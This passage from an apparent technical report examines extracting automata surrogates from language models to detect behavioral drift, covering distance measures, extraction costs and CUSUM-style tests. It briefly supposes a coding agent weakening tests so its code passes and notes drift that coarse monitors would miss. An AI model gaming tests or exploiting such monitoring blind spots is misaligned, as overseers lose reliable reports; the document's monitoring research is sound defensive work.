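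The next-symbol result also requires that, from every hidden state, the HMM has a probability of at least some α > 0 of emitting any given symbol while moving to any given state. The sample size also depends on a number γ, which measures how much the symbols reveal about the hidden state. If two beliefs about the state differ by some amount, the resulting predictions must differ by at least γ times that amount. The bound contains the term 1/(ε⁴ · α² · γ⁴), so a small α or γ greatly increases the number of samples needed.

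With a large vocabulary, α has to be very small. The probabilities of all symbol and next-state combinations add up to 1, so α is at most 1 divided by the number of combinations. With 50,000 tokens and 100 hidden states, α is at most 1 in 5 million, and 1/α² is at least 2.5 × 10¹³. With only four types of agent action and ten states, 1/α² could be as low as 1,600.

No language model is exactly an HMM. Hsu and colleagues show that their whole-text guarantee still holds for a source that is close to an HMM, if the distance between the two is added to the error. They state this extension only for whole texts, where the bound grows with length.

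### Forgetting

Errors need not build up from one prediction to the next, because each new symbol provides evidence about the current hidden state. Hsu and colleagues explain that updating on this evidence with Bayes' rule corrects a mistaken belief about the state. Random transitions between hidden states also help by making the distant past less relevant.

A simple calculation shows the effect of the movement alone. Suppose a hidden chain has two states and stays where it is with probability 0.95 at each step. If two observers disagree about the current state, one step shrinks their disagreement to 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9 of its size. Now suppose that a surrogate's transition probabilities are slightly wrong and add a new error of at most 0.01 at every step. The total is at most

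0.01 · (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.1

however long the sequence gets. If the chain never forgot, the factor would be 1 instead of 0.9, and the bound would reach 0.1 after ten steps and 1 after 100.

*Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) calls this factor the mixing rate, which is the second-largest eigenvalue of the transition matrix. At a rate of 0.9, only 0.5% of an initial disagreement remains after 50 steps, but at a rate of 1 the disagreement can last forever.

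The effect of the EVEN/ODD machine's starting state never fades, because the current state and the symbol written determine each next state. Many entries in its matrices are therefore zero, so α is also zero. Suppose the machine also wrote a rare third symbol, and a surrogate moved to the wrong state after it. The surrogate would then be in ODD whenever the machine was in EVEN, and its predictions would be off by about 0.4 in total variation until the rare symbol occurred again. A PDFA cannot use the poor fit of its predictions to correct such a mistake, whereas an HMM can, because the probability it assigns to each hidden state depends on how well that state explains the symbols.

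A language model that attends to distant tokens may not forget either. To repeat a password from 5,000 tokens back, it must make different predictions for two contexts that differ only in the password, however much identical text follows. An HMM that does this needs separate groups of hidden states for different passwords, with no transitions between the groups until the password is repeated, which violates the condition on α.

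Dai and colleagues gave 12 pretrained language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, sequences from 75 HMMs with four hidden states each. With some exceptions, the models' predictions got closer to those of an optimal predictor as the context grew from 4 to 4,096 symbols. The optimal predictor knew the HMM's parameters, whereas the language models had to infer them from the sequence. This is indirect evidence that early symbols probably still influenced the models' predictions much later, even when those symbols soon had little effect on the optimal predictions.

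This improvement is also a change in behavior as the context grows, so a surrogate fitted to short contexts could become less accurate on longer ones even though the source of the symbols did not change. However, Dai and colleagues did not extract automata or measure how a surrogate's errors grow.

They also trained a small transformer, with one layer and one attention head, on sequences from a single HMM with three hidden states. It attended mainly to a few recent symbols, and its output weights closely matched those of a predictor that sees only the last eight symbols. So forgetting is plausible for some transformers, but an auditor would have to test for it in the model in question.

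### Computing the distance between two automata

Once an auditor has one surrogate for early behavior and another for late behavior, the two must be compared. It is easy to check whether two probabilistic automata are exactly equivalent. Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi, in *On the Computation of Some Standard Distances between Probabilistic Automata*, subtract one automaton from the other to get a weighted finite automaton, then reduce the result to its smallest equivalent form. If no states remain, the original automata are equivalent. The running time grows with the cube of the two automata's combined size. However, surrogates from separate extractions will almost never be exactly equivalent, so an audit needs to measure the distance between them.

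The KL divergence between two PDFAs can be computed efficiently. *Efficient Computation of the Relative Entropy of Probabilistic Automata* (Cortes, Mohri and colleagues) combines the two automata into one machine, each of whose states pairs a state from one with a state from the other. The exact algorithm's running time grows with the cube of this machine's size, and its memory use grows with the square. With 100,000 combined states, it needs a matrix of 10 billion entries, so the paper also provides an approximate algorithm that uses less memory.

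In a small example, two copies of the EVEN/ODD machine, one starting in EVEN and one in ODD, read strings that the first copy writes. On average, the pair is in (EVEN, ODD) 4.71 times and in (ODD, EVEN) 1.76 times before the string ends. Each visit to (EVEN, ODD) contributes 0.396 nats and each visit to (ODD, EVEN) contributes 0.365, for a total of 2.51 nats. Pinsker's inequality is uninformative at this total, even though the strings average only about 5.5 symbols.

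The Hellinger distance is more useful here. It is the square root of the sum of (√P(x) − √Q(x))² over all strings *x*. Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi show how to compute it efficiently for automata in which each string has at most one path, which include PDFAs. Unlike KL divergence, it gives both a lower and an upper bound on total variation distance. For the two copies of the EVEN/ODD machine, these bounds are 0.35 and 0.76.

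Total variation distance is hard to compute. In *Complexity of Comparing Hidden Markov Models*, Lyngsø and Pedersen (2001) proved that comparing two HMMs is NP-hard, whether by the sum of absolute differences in the probabilities they assign to strings (twice the total variation distance) or by the largest difference on any single string. NP-hard problems have no known efficient algorithm, and most researchers believe none exists.

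Squared differences are much easier to compute than absolute differences. Cortes, Mohri and Rastogi expand (P − Q)² into P² − 2PQ + Q² and compute the sum of each term by running automata in parallel. This works for any even power, but odd powers of the absolute difference have no such expansion, and they proved that computing the sum for any odd power is NP-hard.

Squared error is a poor measure for long texts. Suppose two surrogates each generate 20 random bits and then a final bit, which makes the total number of 1s even in one surrogate and odd in the other. They never generate the same string, so their total variation distance is 1. But each string has a probability of only about 1 in a million, so the square root of the summed squared differences is just 0.0014. An auditor who relied on this number would conclude that the surrogates were nearly identical. The bound that Balle and colleagues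 proved for shrinking a WFA also concerns squared error, so it has the same weakness.

Kiefer proved that no algorithm can always decide whether the total variation distance between two HMMs exceeds a given threshold. An algorithm can approximate the distance to any precision, but if the distance equals the threshold exactly, no approximation will show whether it exceeds the threshold. Chen and Kiefer show that the distance can be irrational even when all the automata's probabilities are rational. In one of their examples it is √2/4, about 0.354.

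Kiefer also proved that approximating the distance is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to an NP problem. *On Deterministically Approximating Total Variation Distance* (2023) deals with the easier case of Markov chains with visible states, which correspond to deterministic automata without loops.

These results matter less in practice than they might seem to, because Kiefer's hardness proof requires extreme precision. For strings of ten symbols from an alphabet of four, and an automaton with ten states, the permitted error in the proof is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁷. An auditor would be happy with 0.05, and sampling can provide that. The total variation distance between P and Q equals the average of

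max(0, 1 − Q(x) / P(x))

over strings *x* drawn from P. Each term lies between 0 and 1, so 1,000 samples give the distance to within about 0.043 with 95% confidence, regardless of the strings' length. The same method can compare a language model with a PDFA or an HMM, provided the auditor can get the model's probabilities. KL divergence lacks this advantage because the logarithm of P(x)/Q(x) can be arbitrarily large, and Cortes, Mohri and colleagues warn that estimating it accurately may take very large samples.

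### Comparing an automaton with a recurrent network

Marzouk and de la Higuera (2020) proved in *Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* that no algorithm given a recurrent network's weights can always decide whether the network and a PDFA define the same distribution. The result holds even for networks with a single hidden layer that use ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero.

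Their proof amounts to an example of undetectable drift. They build a network over the single letter *a* that simulates a computer program in its internal state. While the program runs, the network either writes another *a* or stops, each with probability 0.5, exactly like a one-state PDFA. If the program halts, the probability of another *a* rises to 2/3. The network and the PDFA are equivalent if and only if the program runs forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program. No algorithm can compute any distance between such networks and automata either, because the distance is zero exactly when they are equivalent.

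The construction requires numbers with unlimited precision, which real networks can't store. It also allows the change to occur at any length, while an auditor usually cares about contexts up to some limit. Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that checking equivalence up to a given length is still EXP-hard, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the input. But the length is written in binary in the input, so a limit of 10,000 tokens takes only 14 digits. If the alphabet has only one letter, an auditor can check all lengths up to 10,000 by running the network for 10,000 steps.

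They also considered networks that define a valid probability distribution and measured distance by the largest difference in probability on any single string. An algorithm can decide whether this difference exceeds a threshold *c*. It checks strings until those checked have a total probability of at least 1 − *c* under both the network and the automaton. No remaining string can then differ by more than *c*.

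The problem is NP-hard when only strings up to a certain length are considered, even for LSTMs and networks with finite precision. The difficulty in this proof comes from the automaton, which follows many hidden paths at once. The network used in the proof has no memory and gives the same next-symbol probabilities at every step. The proof therefore does not show that the problem is hard for PDFAs, which follow a single path.

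### The guarantee a drift audit needs

Most surrogates of a language model cannot closely match its distribution over whole texts of thousands of tokens. The low logit rank theorem of Golowich and colleagues guarantees such a match only under conditions that real models are far from meeting. A weaker guarantee is enough for a drift audit, which compares a model's next-token predictions in early contexts with those in late ones.

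The surrogate has to be close to the model over a short window, such as the next 20 symbols, on average over real contexts of each length. The error then depends on the length of the window, not on the thousands of symbols before it. An average total variation of 0.003 per symbol, or an average KL divergence of 0.00036 nats per symbol, is enough to keep the total variation over 20 symbols within 0.06. To meet the same limit over 10,000 symbols, the KL divergence per symbol would have to be 500 times smaller.

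The test contexts must include some from late in the sequence, since an auditor can't assume that early symbols stop affecting a language model's predictions. The surrogate also has to read each context from the beginning, as it would in use, because a wrong transition at symbol 500 may still affect its state at symbol 5,000. Starting it at the beginning of the test window, in whichever state fits best, would hide that error.

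If the symbols are tokens and the model's probabilities are available, the auditor can estimate the error directly by sampling. The auditor collects contexts from late in the sequence, has the model write 20 tokens after each, and compares the probabilities that the model and the surrogate give to those tokens. With 10,000 contexts, the margin of error is about 0.014.

A coarse alphabet makes this harder. The probability that an agent edits a file, for example, is the sum of the probabilities of every text that would lead it to do so, and no single query returns that sum. The auditor can still check particular properties by counting, but the counts are then enough to tell whether those properties have changed. A surrogate adds information only about properties the auditor didn't count, and its estimates of those are only as reliable as its match to the model over the whole window.

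## How do cost and size limit extraction?

For any language model with a limited context window, some finite automaton matches it exactly. That automaton is far too large to build, so an auditor has to use an approximation. The computation needed to extract one grows quickly with vocabulary size and context length.

### An exact automaton with too many states

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) treats a language model as a Markov chain whose state is the current content of the context window. With a vocabulary of T tokens and a window of K tokens, the chain is finite, with about T^K states. If T and K are both 100,000, it has about 10^500,000 states.

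Most of these states are gibberish. *Memory as a Markov Matrix* (2026) suggests T · b^(K−1) as a more reasonable count, where b is the typical number of plausible next tokens. Even with only two plausible tokens at each point, about 10^30,000 states would remain.

The exact chain would not help detect drift even if someone could store it. Until the context window is full, each step adds a token to the state, so the chain never returns to an earlier state. Late states therefore differ from early ones whether or not the model's behavior has changed. A useful surrogate has to merge contexts after which the model behaves similarly.

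### The cost of queries

Query methods determine which contexts to merge by querying the model. For every prefix in its table, the learner has to check where each one-token extension leads. With 5,000 prefixes, the limit that Weiss and colleagues used, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 500 million extensions, and each needs at least one query of its own. Storing one full next-token distribution per extension, at two bytes per probability, would take 100 terabytes. The networks in their main comparison had at most 60 symbols, which gives only 300,000 extensions for the same number of prefixes.

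Skipping improbable tokens greatly reduces the number of extensions a learner has to check. After any prefix, at most 100 tokens can have a probability of 0.01 or more, so a learner that ignores the others has at most 500,000 extensions to check. Long contexts create a different problem, because a single counterexample of 5,000 tokens would fill the table if the learner added it with all its prefixes.

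The logit matrices of Golowich and colleagues raise similar difficulties. Storing all 10^13 entries of one of their main matrices would take 20 terabytes. Keeping only 50 tokens per future reduces this to 10 gigabytes, but the model still has to process 100 million combinations of a history and a future, because each run returns the logits of all tokens anyway.

If each history had 10,000 tokens and the model reread it for every future, it would process about a trillion tokens. An auditor who runs the model locally can instead read each history once and save the intermediate results. With futures of 20 tokens, this reduces the total to about 2 billion. Each token in a future still takes more computation than it would after a short history, because a transformer's attention covers the whole context.

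Auditors of commercial models often can't see the full next-token distribution. Suppose an interface returns the probabilities of only the 20 most likely tokens, and these add up to 0.98. If the auditor treats all other tokens as one symbol, the measured total variation distance from a surrogate will be too low by at most 0.02. But the auditor can't compute the logit matrix, because centering a logit requires the average logit over all tokens.

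If the interface returns only sampled text, estimating one probability to within 0.05 with 95% confidence takes up to about 400 samples. For 500,000 extensions, that comes to up to about 200 million samples, each drawn after a prefix that may be long.

### Fitting probabilities to a chosen structure

Fixing the automaton's states and transitions first, and using the model only to set the probabilities, reduces computation. *Approximating Probabilistic Models as Weighted Finite Automata* (Suresh, Roark and colleagues, 2021) shows how to minimize the KL divergence from the model to the automaton for the chosen structure.

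Imagine that the model writes texts while the automaton reads along. Let c(x, q) be the expected number of times per text that the automaton is in state *q* when the model writes the symbol *x*. The best probabilities are then

p(x | q) = c(x, q) / (sum of c(y, q) over all symbols y)

Each state thus gets the average of the model's next-token distributions over all contexts that lead to it, weighted by how often they occur. Nobody can sum over all contexts of a neural model, so Suresh and colleagues sample N texts from it and average over those. At each position they use the model's whole next-token distribution, which gives a less noisy estimate than counting only the sampled tokens. The computation required is proportional to N, to the average length of the texts and to the vocabulary size, so the method could handle long texts.

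This averaging can hide drift, though. Suppose the automaton visits a state equally often early and late, and the model gives some token a probability of 0.6 in early contexts and 0.2 in late ones. The automaton will give it 0.4 throughout. It can represent the change only if it sends early and late contexts to different states.

To save memory, Suresh and colleagues used automata in which a state lists only some of the possible next words and refers the rest to a state with a shorter history. The formula no longer gives the best probabilities for these automata, so the researchers search for the best ones step by step, which may find only a local optimum.

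They tested the method on an LSTM trained on 132 million words of broadcast news, with a vocabulary of about 32,000 words. The automata were trigram models, which look back two words. The first four automata listed below had about 2 million n-grams.

| Model | Perplexity on test text |
|---|---|
| LSTM | 60.5 |
| Automaton fitted to the LSTM, structure from the training text | 140.8 |
| Automaton fitted to the LSTM, structure from the LSTM's samples | 143.9 |
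| Trigram model trained on the training text | 144.4 |
| Trigram model trained on the LSTM's samples | 151.8 |
| Automaton fitted to the LSTM, structure from the test text (11 million n-grams) | 81 |

The fitted automata barely improved on an ordinary trigram model. Suresh and colleagues also kept the first automaton's structure and fitted its probabilities directly to the test text, which gave a perplexity of 121.1. If their search found the true optimum, that is the lowest perplexity the structure can reach on that text. A structure taken from the test text lowered the perplexity to 81, so they conclude that most of the shortfall comes from the structure.

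The best practical automaton does worse than the LSTM by 0.84 nats per word, over 2,000 times the 0.00036 nats per symbol that would guarantee a close match over 20 symbols. The comparison is rough because the test text was written by people, not generated by the LSTM.

### Hidden Markov models distilled from language models

Researchers have built larger surrogates for constrained generation, in which a program makes a language model's output meet a condition, such as containing certain keywords. The program guides the choice of each token using the probability that the rest of the text will meet the condition. Computing this probability with the language model would require summing over exponentially many continuations, but an HMM can compute it quickly.

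The researchers sample many texts from the language model and train an HMM to maximize their likelihood, which is equivalent to minimizing the KL divergence from the language model to the HMM. This method requires only sampled text, so it works even with an interface that returns no probabilities.

Zhang, Dang and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Control for Autoregressive Language Generation*, introduced a system of this kind called GeLaTo. They trained its HMM with expectation–maximization for 40 rounds, drawing 200,000 new texts in each. Zhang, Kung and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptable Logical Control for Large Language Models*, extended the idea to a 7-billion-parameter model with a system called Ctrl-G. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025), in *TRACE Back from the Future*, used HMMs to reduce toxic output. Yidou-Weng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Tractable Distributions of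 Language Model Continuations*, tried to make the HMM more sensitive to context with a method called LTLA.

| System | Language model | Hidden states | Sampled texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeLaTo | GPT2-large | 4,096 | 8 million |
| Ctrl-G | TULU2-7B | 32,768 | 5 million |
| TRACE | GPT2-large and Gemma-2B | 4,096 | 10 million per model |
| LTLA | GPT2-large | typically 4,096 | 10 million |

Extraction takes modest compute. For GPT2-large, Weng and colleagues needed about 18 hours to sample the texts and two hours to train the HMM, on a single GPU. But these surrogates are too large for a person to read. The HMM in Ctrl-G has about 2 billion parameters, half of them in the table of transitions between hidden states.

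The texts are also very short. GeLaTo and LTLA used samples of 32 tokens from GPT2-large, and Ctrl-G's evaluation asked for passages of at most 32 words. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (Sun and Meel, September 2026) still limited outputs to 64 tokens, using HMMs with only 128 hidden states. Ten million texts of 32 tokens contain 320 million tokens, enough for only 32,000 texts of 10,000 tokens.

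Running an HMM over a long context would be practical. When Zhang and colleagues timed Ctrl-G, the language model's own time per token grew with sequence length, but the time the HMM added per token stayed the same. But nobody in this line of work has tested whether an HMM still fits the language model after thousands of tokens.

### How well the HMMs fit

These papers mostly evaluate an HMM by how well it steers the language model. In GeLaTo, the generated sentences improved as the HMM's fit improved. In TRACE, training the HMM for Gemma-2B on 10 million texts instead of 1 million lowered a toxicity score from 0.195 to 0.189. Good steering is only weak evidence that the HMM closely fits the language model, because the language model still supplies the token probabilities and the HMM only adjusts them.

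Sun and Meel's algorithm estimates the probability that text generated by an HMM will meet a condition. In their tests, the largest error was about 0.3%. They point out that their guarantees do not cover the difference between the HMM and the language model.

Yidou-Weng and colleagues measured the fit more directly and found that the predictions of ordinary HMMs often don't reflect the context. They gave an HMM trained on GPT2-large the opening "they fired the coach after just one", then replaced "coach" with "employee". The HMM's predictions for the next word hardly changed, although a word like "season" fits only the version with "coach".

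LTLA addresses this by using the language model to encode the context. A small added layer turns the language model's internal vector into probabilities over the HMM's hidden states, and the HMM predicts the continuation from those probabilities. This reduced perplexity by 10–15% over whole continuations and by 60% for the next token.

Because GPT2-large generated the test texts, a 60% lower perplexity means that the improved model's KL divergence from GPT2-large was 0.92 nats lower than the ordinary HMM's. KL divergence can't be negative, so the ordinary HMM's next-token predictions diverged from GPT2-large's by at least 0.92 nats on average. An auditor could use LTLA's hidden-state probabilities as a compact summary of a context, but LTLA can't replace the language model because it needs that model to read the context.

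Yidou-Weng and colleagues also proved a limit that training can't remove. An HMM carries information forward only through its current hidden state, so the text so far can give it at most log₂(*h*) bits of information about the continuation, where *h* is the number of hidden states. For the 32,768 states in Ctrl-G, that is 15 bits. Identifying one token picked at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 16.6 bits, so this HMM couldn't reliably store even one such token. Each extra bit doubles the number of states and quadruples the size of the transition table.

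An HMM can have more states if its tables are structured to have fewer free parameters. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used such a table to train an HMM with 152,100 hidden states on image captions from a vision-language model. But in their tests on GPT2-large, a structured HMM with 16,384 states was not clearly better than an ordinary one with 1,024 states that needed a similar amount of computation.

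Fifteen bits could still be enough to represent drift, since recording whether a model has departed from its usual behavior takes only one bit. But an HMM trained on 32-token texts can't learn to record a change that takes thousands of tokens to appear. Yidou-Weng and colleagues used LTLA on GPT-2 continuations of 1,000 tokens, where it lowered the average maximum toxicity score from 0.369 to 0.156. The steering therefore still works at this length, but this result doesn't measure how closely the HMM matches the language model.

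### Replacing tokens with a few symbols

The most practical way to reduce the computation needed for extraction is to replace tokens with labels for tool calls, classes of answers (such as "refuses" and "complies") or topics. With ten symbols, a table of 5,000 prefixes has only 50,000 one-symbol extensions. A PDFA with 20 states and ten symbols has at most 200 transitions, few enough to check by hand.

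The sequences also get shorter. The main ContextEcho session would become a string of 9,643 symbols, one for each agent step regardless of the step's length. Spelling tokens out as characters also shrinks the alphabet, without losing information. Suresh and colleagues built a character model of English with about 56,000 states this way. But spelling makes every context several times longer, and a drift audit needs shorter ones.

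An auditor can't get the probability of most labels from a single query, but questions with one-token answers are an exception. If the model has to answer "yes" or "no", the auditor can use one query to get the probabilities of all the tokens that count as "yes" and add them up.

Merging symbols can reduce the total variation distance between two distributions but never increase it. In the EVEN/ODD machine, the next-symbol distributions of the two states are 0.4 apart. If an auditor merges *a* and *b* into one symbol, "continue", the distributions become (0.9, 0.1) in EVEN and (0.7, 0.3) in ODD, which are only 0.2 apart.

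The merging also hides which state the machine is in, because only a *b* changes the state. The auditor can see only the average chance of stopping, which is 0.1 at the start, 0.167 after one symbol and about 0.164 from then on. The process looks almost constant, although the machine keeps switching between stopping chances of 0.1 and 0.3. A two-state HMM can still represent the process exactly, but a two-state PDFA no longer can.

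A change in the symbols is therefore evidence of a change in the text, but the text can also change without changing the symbols. For example, if "edits a file" is a single symbol, the sequence of symbols may look the same after a coding agent starts weakening tests so that its code passes. Topic labels would likewise not reveal that a model is getting more facts wrong while staying on topic.

A change in the classifier's error rate can also look like a change in the model's refusal rate. Suppose a model refuses 30% of requests throughout a session, and a classifier detects 90% of the refusals. If it wrongly flags 5% of the other answers early on and 10% later, perhaps because late answers are more hesitant, the measured refusal rate rises from 30.5% to 34%. This rise reflects a change in the text of the answers, not in how often the model refuses. An auditor could discover this by checking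 samples of early and late labels by hand.

With a finer alphabet, auditors can detect more kinds of change, but they need more data. With 1,000 observations of a state, the estimated distribution over four equally likely symbols has an average error of about 0.02 in total variation. The error is about 0.055 with 20 symbols and about 0.13 with 100, which is enough to hide all but large changes. Auditors can keep the alphabet small by giving separate symbols to the behaviors that matter most, such as editing a test file, and grouping the rest. If they keep the raw text, they can relabel it later without running the model again.

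## How can an extracted automaton be turned into a drift test?

An auditor can use a surrogate extracted from a model's early behavior to look for drift in three ways. They can measure how well it predicts late behavior, add up the evidence for a particular change, or extract a second surrogate from late behavior and compare the two. These designs combine standard statistical tests with the extraction methods. Unless they come from a named study, the reasoning and worked numbers are analysis, not experimental results.

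### Scoring late behavior with an early surrogate

In the simplest test, the surrogate Q₀ reads a session from the beginning, and the auditor records how well it predicts each symbol in a late window of *n* steps:

loss = −(1/n) · (sum of log Q₀(xₜ | x₁ … xₜ₋₁) over the window)

The auditor compares the automaton's loss on later windows with its loss on early windows not used in the extraction. A clear rise suggests that the language model's behavior has changed.

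Suppose the surrogate has a state in which it gives a coding agent a 0.8 probability of running its tests next, but late in a session the true probability is 0.6. The expected loss per visit to this state rises from 0.500 to 0.778 nats. Of this increase, 0.173 nats comes from the fact that a 60–40 choice is harder to predict than an 80–20 one, even for a perfect predictor. Only the remaining 0.105 nats is the KL divergence of the late behavior from the surrogate.

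The loss can also fall or stay the same during drift. If the agent began to run its tests every time, the loss would fall to 0.223 nats. For a case where it stays the same, suppose the surrogate gives three symbols probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the model stops using the third and uses the second twice as often. The loss stays at 1.04 nats, although the total variation distance between the surrogate and the model is now 0.25.

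An auditor who can query the model's probabilities P can avoid both problems by averaging log(P/Q₀) instead. The average estimates the KL divergence, which is 0.347 nats in the three-symbol example. The calculation need not take much time. *Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (2025) tracks a similar ratio between a language model and a weaker "skeleton" model, and its full procedure added about 12% to the generation time of LLaMA-2-7B.

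A drift test has to compare the model with something other than its own current distribution, and a surrogate extracted early on can serve that purpose. Ettifouri, Belfatmi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Calibrated e-CUSUM Decoding for Quantized Reasoning Models* why monitoring only the model's own log-probabilities fails. When a model samples a token from its own distribution, the token's log-probability plus the distribution's entropy averages zero, whatever the model is doing. If the model keeps confidently repeating one sentence, both numbers are close to zero at every step. On artificial token streams, a monitor of this kind raised an alarm on 63% of the healthy streams but only 42% of the confident loops.

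### Adding up evidence for a specific change

A test can be more sensitive if the auditor decides in advance which change to look for. Let Q₀ be the surrogate and Q₁ a copy with altered probabilities. Each new symbol provides log(Q₁/Q₀) nats of evidence for the altered version. The sequential probability ratio test adds up this evidence from the start of the session and stops when the total crosses an upper or lower threshold. The test assumes that one of the two automata produced the whole sequence.

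Drift may begin at any step, so a cumulative-sum test (CUSUM) suits it better. It resets the total to zero whenever the total becomes negative:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + log(Q₁(xₜ | past) / Q₀(xₜ | past)))

The auditor raises an alarm when Sₜ reaches a threshold *h*. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) notes that Sₜ equals the evidence summed from whichever starting point gives the largest total. That paper applies the test within a single chain of reasoning to find the step at which a model becomes confident.

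In the coding agent's state, Q₀ gives running the tests a probability of 0.8, and the auditor sets Q₁ to 0.6. Each time the agent runs its tests, the total changes by ln(0.6/0.8) = −0.288. Each time it does anything else, the total changes by ln(0.4/0.2) = +0.693. If the late probability really is 0.6, the average evidence per visit is

0.6 · (−0.288) + 0.4 · 0.693 = 0.105 nats

The total then takes about 66 visits to reach a threshold of ln 1000, or 6.91 nats. If the agent is in this state at one step in 20, that is about 1,300 steps. Before the change, the evidence averages −0.092 nats per visit, so the total keeps returning to zero.

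The auditor may guess the size of the change wrongly. The table shows the effect when the late probability is 0.6:

| Probability in Q₁ | Average evidence per visit | Visits to reach ln 1000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.082 | 84 |
| 0.6 | 0.105 | 66 |
| 0.4 | 0.024 | 293 |
| 0.3 | −0.087 | no steady rise |
| 0.9 | −0.207 | no steady rise |

A cautious guess delays detection only slightly, but a guess that is much too large, or in the wrong direction, can make the test miss the drift. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) shows that an auditor can guard against this by running tests for several alternatives at once and averaging their statistics (before taking logarithms), without losing control of false alarms. Averaging four alternatives raises the evidence needed by at most ln 4, or about 13 extra visits in this example.

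In a surrogate with many states, the evidence per step depends on which states the session visits. *On the Sequential Probability Ratio Test in Hidden Markov Models* (Darwin and Kiefer, 2022) proves that the average evidence per step converges to a limit as the sequence grows, though different runs may have different limits. For small error rates, the expected length of the test is approximately the threshold divided by this limit. The limit can be computed in polynomial time for deterministic automata, so an auditor with a PDFA could calculate in advance how long a test for a given change would take.

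The test can take a very long time to reach a decision. One example uses five-state HMMs based on sleep recordings from 51 healthy and 51 ill people. The evidence grows by only about 0.008 nats per 30-second interval, so reaching a threshold of ln 1000 would take about seven hours of sleep. In another example, half of all runs enter a part of the automaton where both hypotheses give the same predictions, so the test may never end. The same would happen in an audit if an agent drifted only in a state that it never visited again. In contrast, a symbol with zero probability under Q₀ triggers an alarm at once, so the auditor should give every symbol at least a small probability.

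CUSUM is a good default when the two automata are accurate. *Asymptotic operating characteristics of an optimal change point detection* credits Fuh (2003) with proving that, for HMMs, CUSUM minimizes the worst-case detection delay in the limit of rare false alarms. With a threshold of ln 1000, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1,000 observations. In the example, it is roughly 17,000 visits.

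That may still be too short for a long session. The chance of a false alarm within *n* steps is at most n · e^(−h), so keeping it below 1% over the 9,643 steps of the main ContextEcho session requires a threshold of about 13.8 nats. This doubles the detection time in the example to 132 visits. Because the threshold grows only with the logarithm of the session's length, a much stricter limit on false alarms delays detection relatively little.

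Real detectors can be much slower than the theory allows. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied this theory to the moment when a model starts to write unsupported claims, using 2,700 generated texts from the RAGTruth benchmark. At one false alarm per 100 tokens, the theoretical minimum delay was about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors took 11–13 tokens and caught less than a third of the onsets. A CUSUM test took 41 tokens because it relied on a simple Gaussian model that fitted the data badly.

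An inaccurate surrogate can also cause false alarms. Suppose the agent runs its tests with probability 0.7 throughout the session, but the surrogate's probability is 0.8, an error within the tolerance of 0.1 that Weiss and colleagues used. The evidence for Q₁ then averages +0.007 nats per visit, so the test will eventually report drift even though the agent hasn't changed.

### Comparing an early and a late automaton

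An auditor who doesn't know what change to expect can extract one automaton from early windows and another from late ones. *Adaptively Learning Probabilistic Deterministic Automata from Data Streams* (Balle, Castro and Gavaldà, 2014) describes a precedent, an algorithm that learns PDFAs from a stream and can use various tests to detect when the stream changes.

Comparing two WFAs by subtracting their matrices does not work, because many different matrices define the same function. Take any invertible matrix M, and replace the start vector *s* with sM, each symbol's matrix A(x) with M⁻¹A(x)M, and the end vector *t* with M⁻¹t. When we multiply these to get a string's weight, every M meets an M⁻¹ and cancels. Here is the EVEN/ODD machine before and after such a change of basis, using an M with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1):

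```
                 before            after
start vector     (1, 0)            (1, 1)

matrix for a     0.6   0           0.6   0.4
                 0     0.2         0     0.2

matrix for b     0     0.3        -0.5  -0.2
                 0.5   0           0.5   0.5

end vector       (0.1, 0.3)        (-0.2, 0.3)
```

Both versions give the string *aba* a probability of 0.0108, yet their entries differ by as much as 1. An auditor who compared the entries would wrongly conclude that the behavior had changed a lot. This is likely in practice with spectral extraction, which chooses the basis from the data, so slightly different data can lead to a different basis.

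WFAs that compute the same function may also differ in size, but *On the Complexity of Equivalence and Minimisation for Q-weighted Automata* (2013) explains that the smallest ones differ only by a change of basis. *Notes on Equivalence and Minimization of Weighted Automata* (2020) shows how to minimize a WFA in two stages, first removing the directions of the state space that no prefix can reach, and then those that don't affect the weight of any suffix.

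The safest way to compare the automata is by their predictions. The auditor can run both on the same contexts and compare their next-symbol distributions, or compute a distance between the automata, such as the Hellinger distance, and subtract both automata's approximation errors.

Some internal quantities also don't depend on the basis. For example, the eigenvalues of the matrix for *a* are 0.6 and 0.2 in both versions above. If two minimal automata have different eigenvalues for the same symbol, they compute different functions, but equal eigenvalues don't prove that the functions are the same. If one copy of the machine starts in EVEN and another starts in ODD, their matrices are identical but they give strings different probabilities.

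Another option is to convert both automata to the singular value automaton of Balle and colleagues, whose entries are unique up to signs if all the singular values are different. But if two singular values are nearly equal, a little noise can swap or mix the corresponding states and change the entries sharply.

PDFAs are easier to compare because the smallest PDFA for a distribution is unique except for the names of its states. The auditor can match the states by following the same strings through both PDFAs. But the clustering step in a tolerance-based extraction can group similar prefixes differently in two runs, so the two PDFAs may have different states and transitions even if the model hasn't drifted.

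Before the comparison, the early automaton also has to read the session up to the late window. Otherwise the two automata may seem to follow different rules when they only start in different states.

Sampling noise alone will make the two automata differ. With 100 visits to the coding agent's state in each window, the drop from 0.8 to 0.6 is about 3.2 standard errors. That is strong evidence of drift if the auditor chose this state in advance. But if they search an automaton with 200 transitions for the largest difference, they have about a 27% chance of finding one this large from noise alone, assuming the comparisons are independent. To measure the noise, the auditor can extract two automata from separate sets of early sessions. To count as evidence of drift, the distance between the early and late automata should clearly exceed the distance between these two.

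### Drift depends on the surrogate

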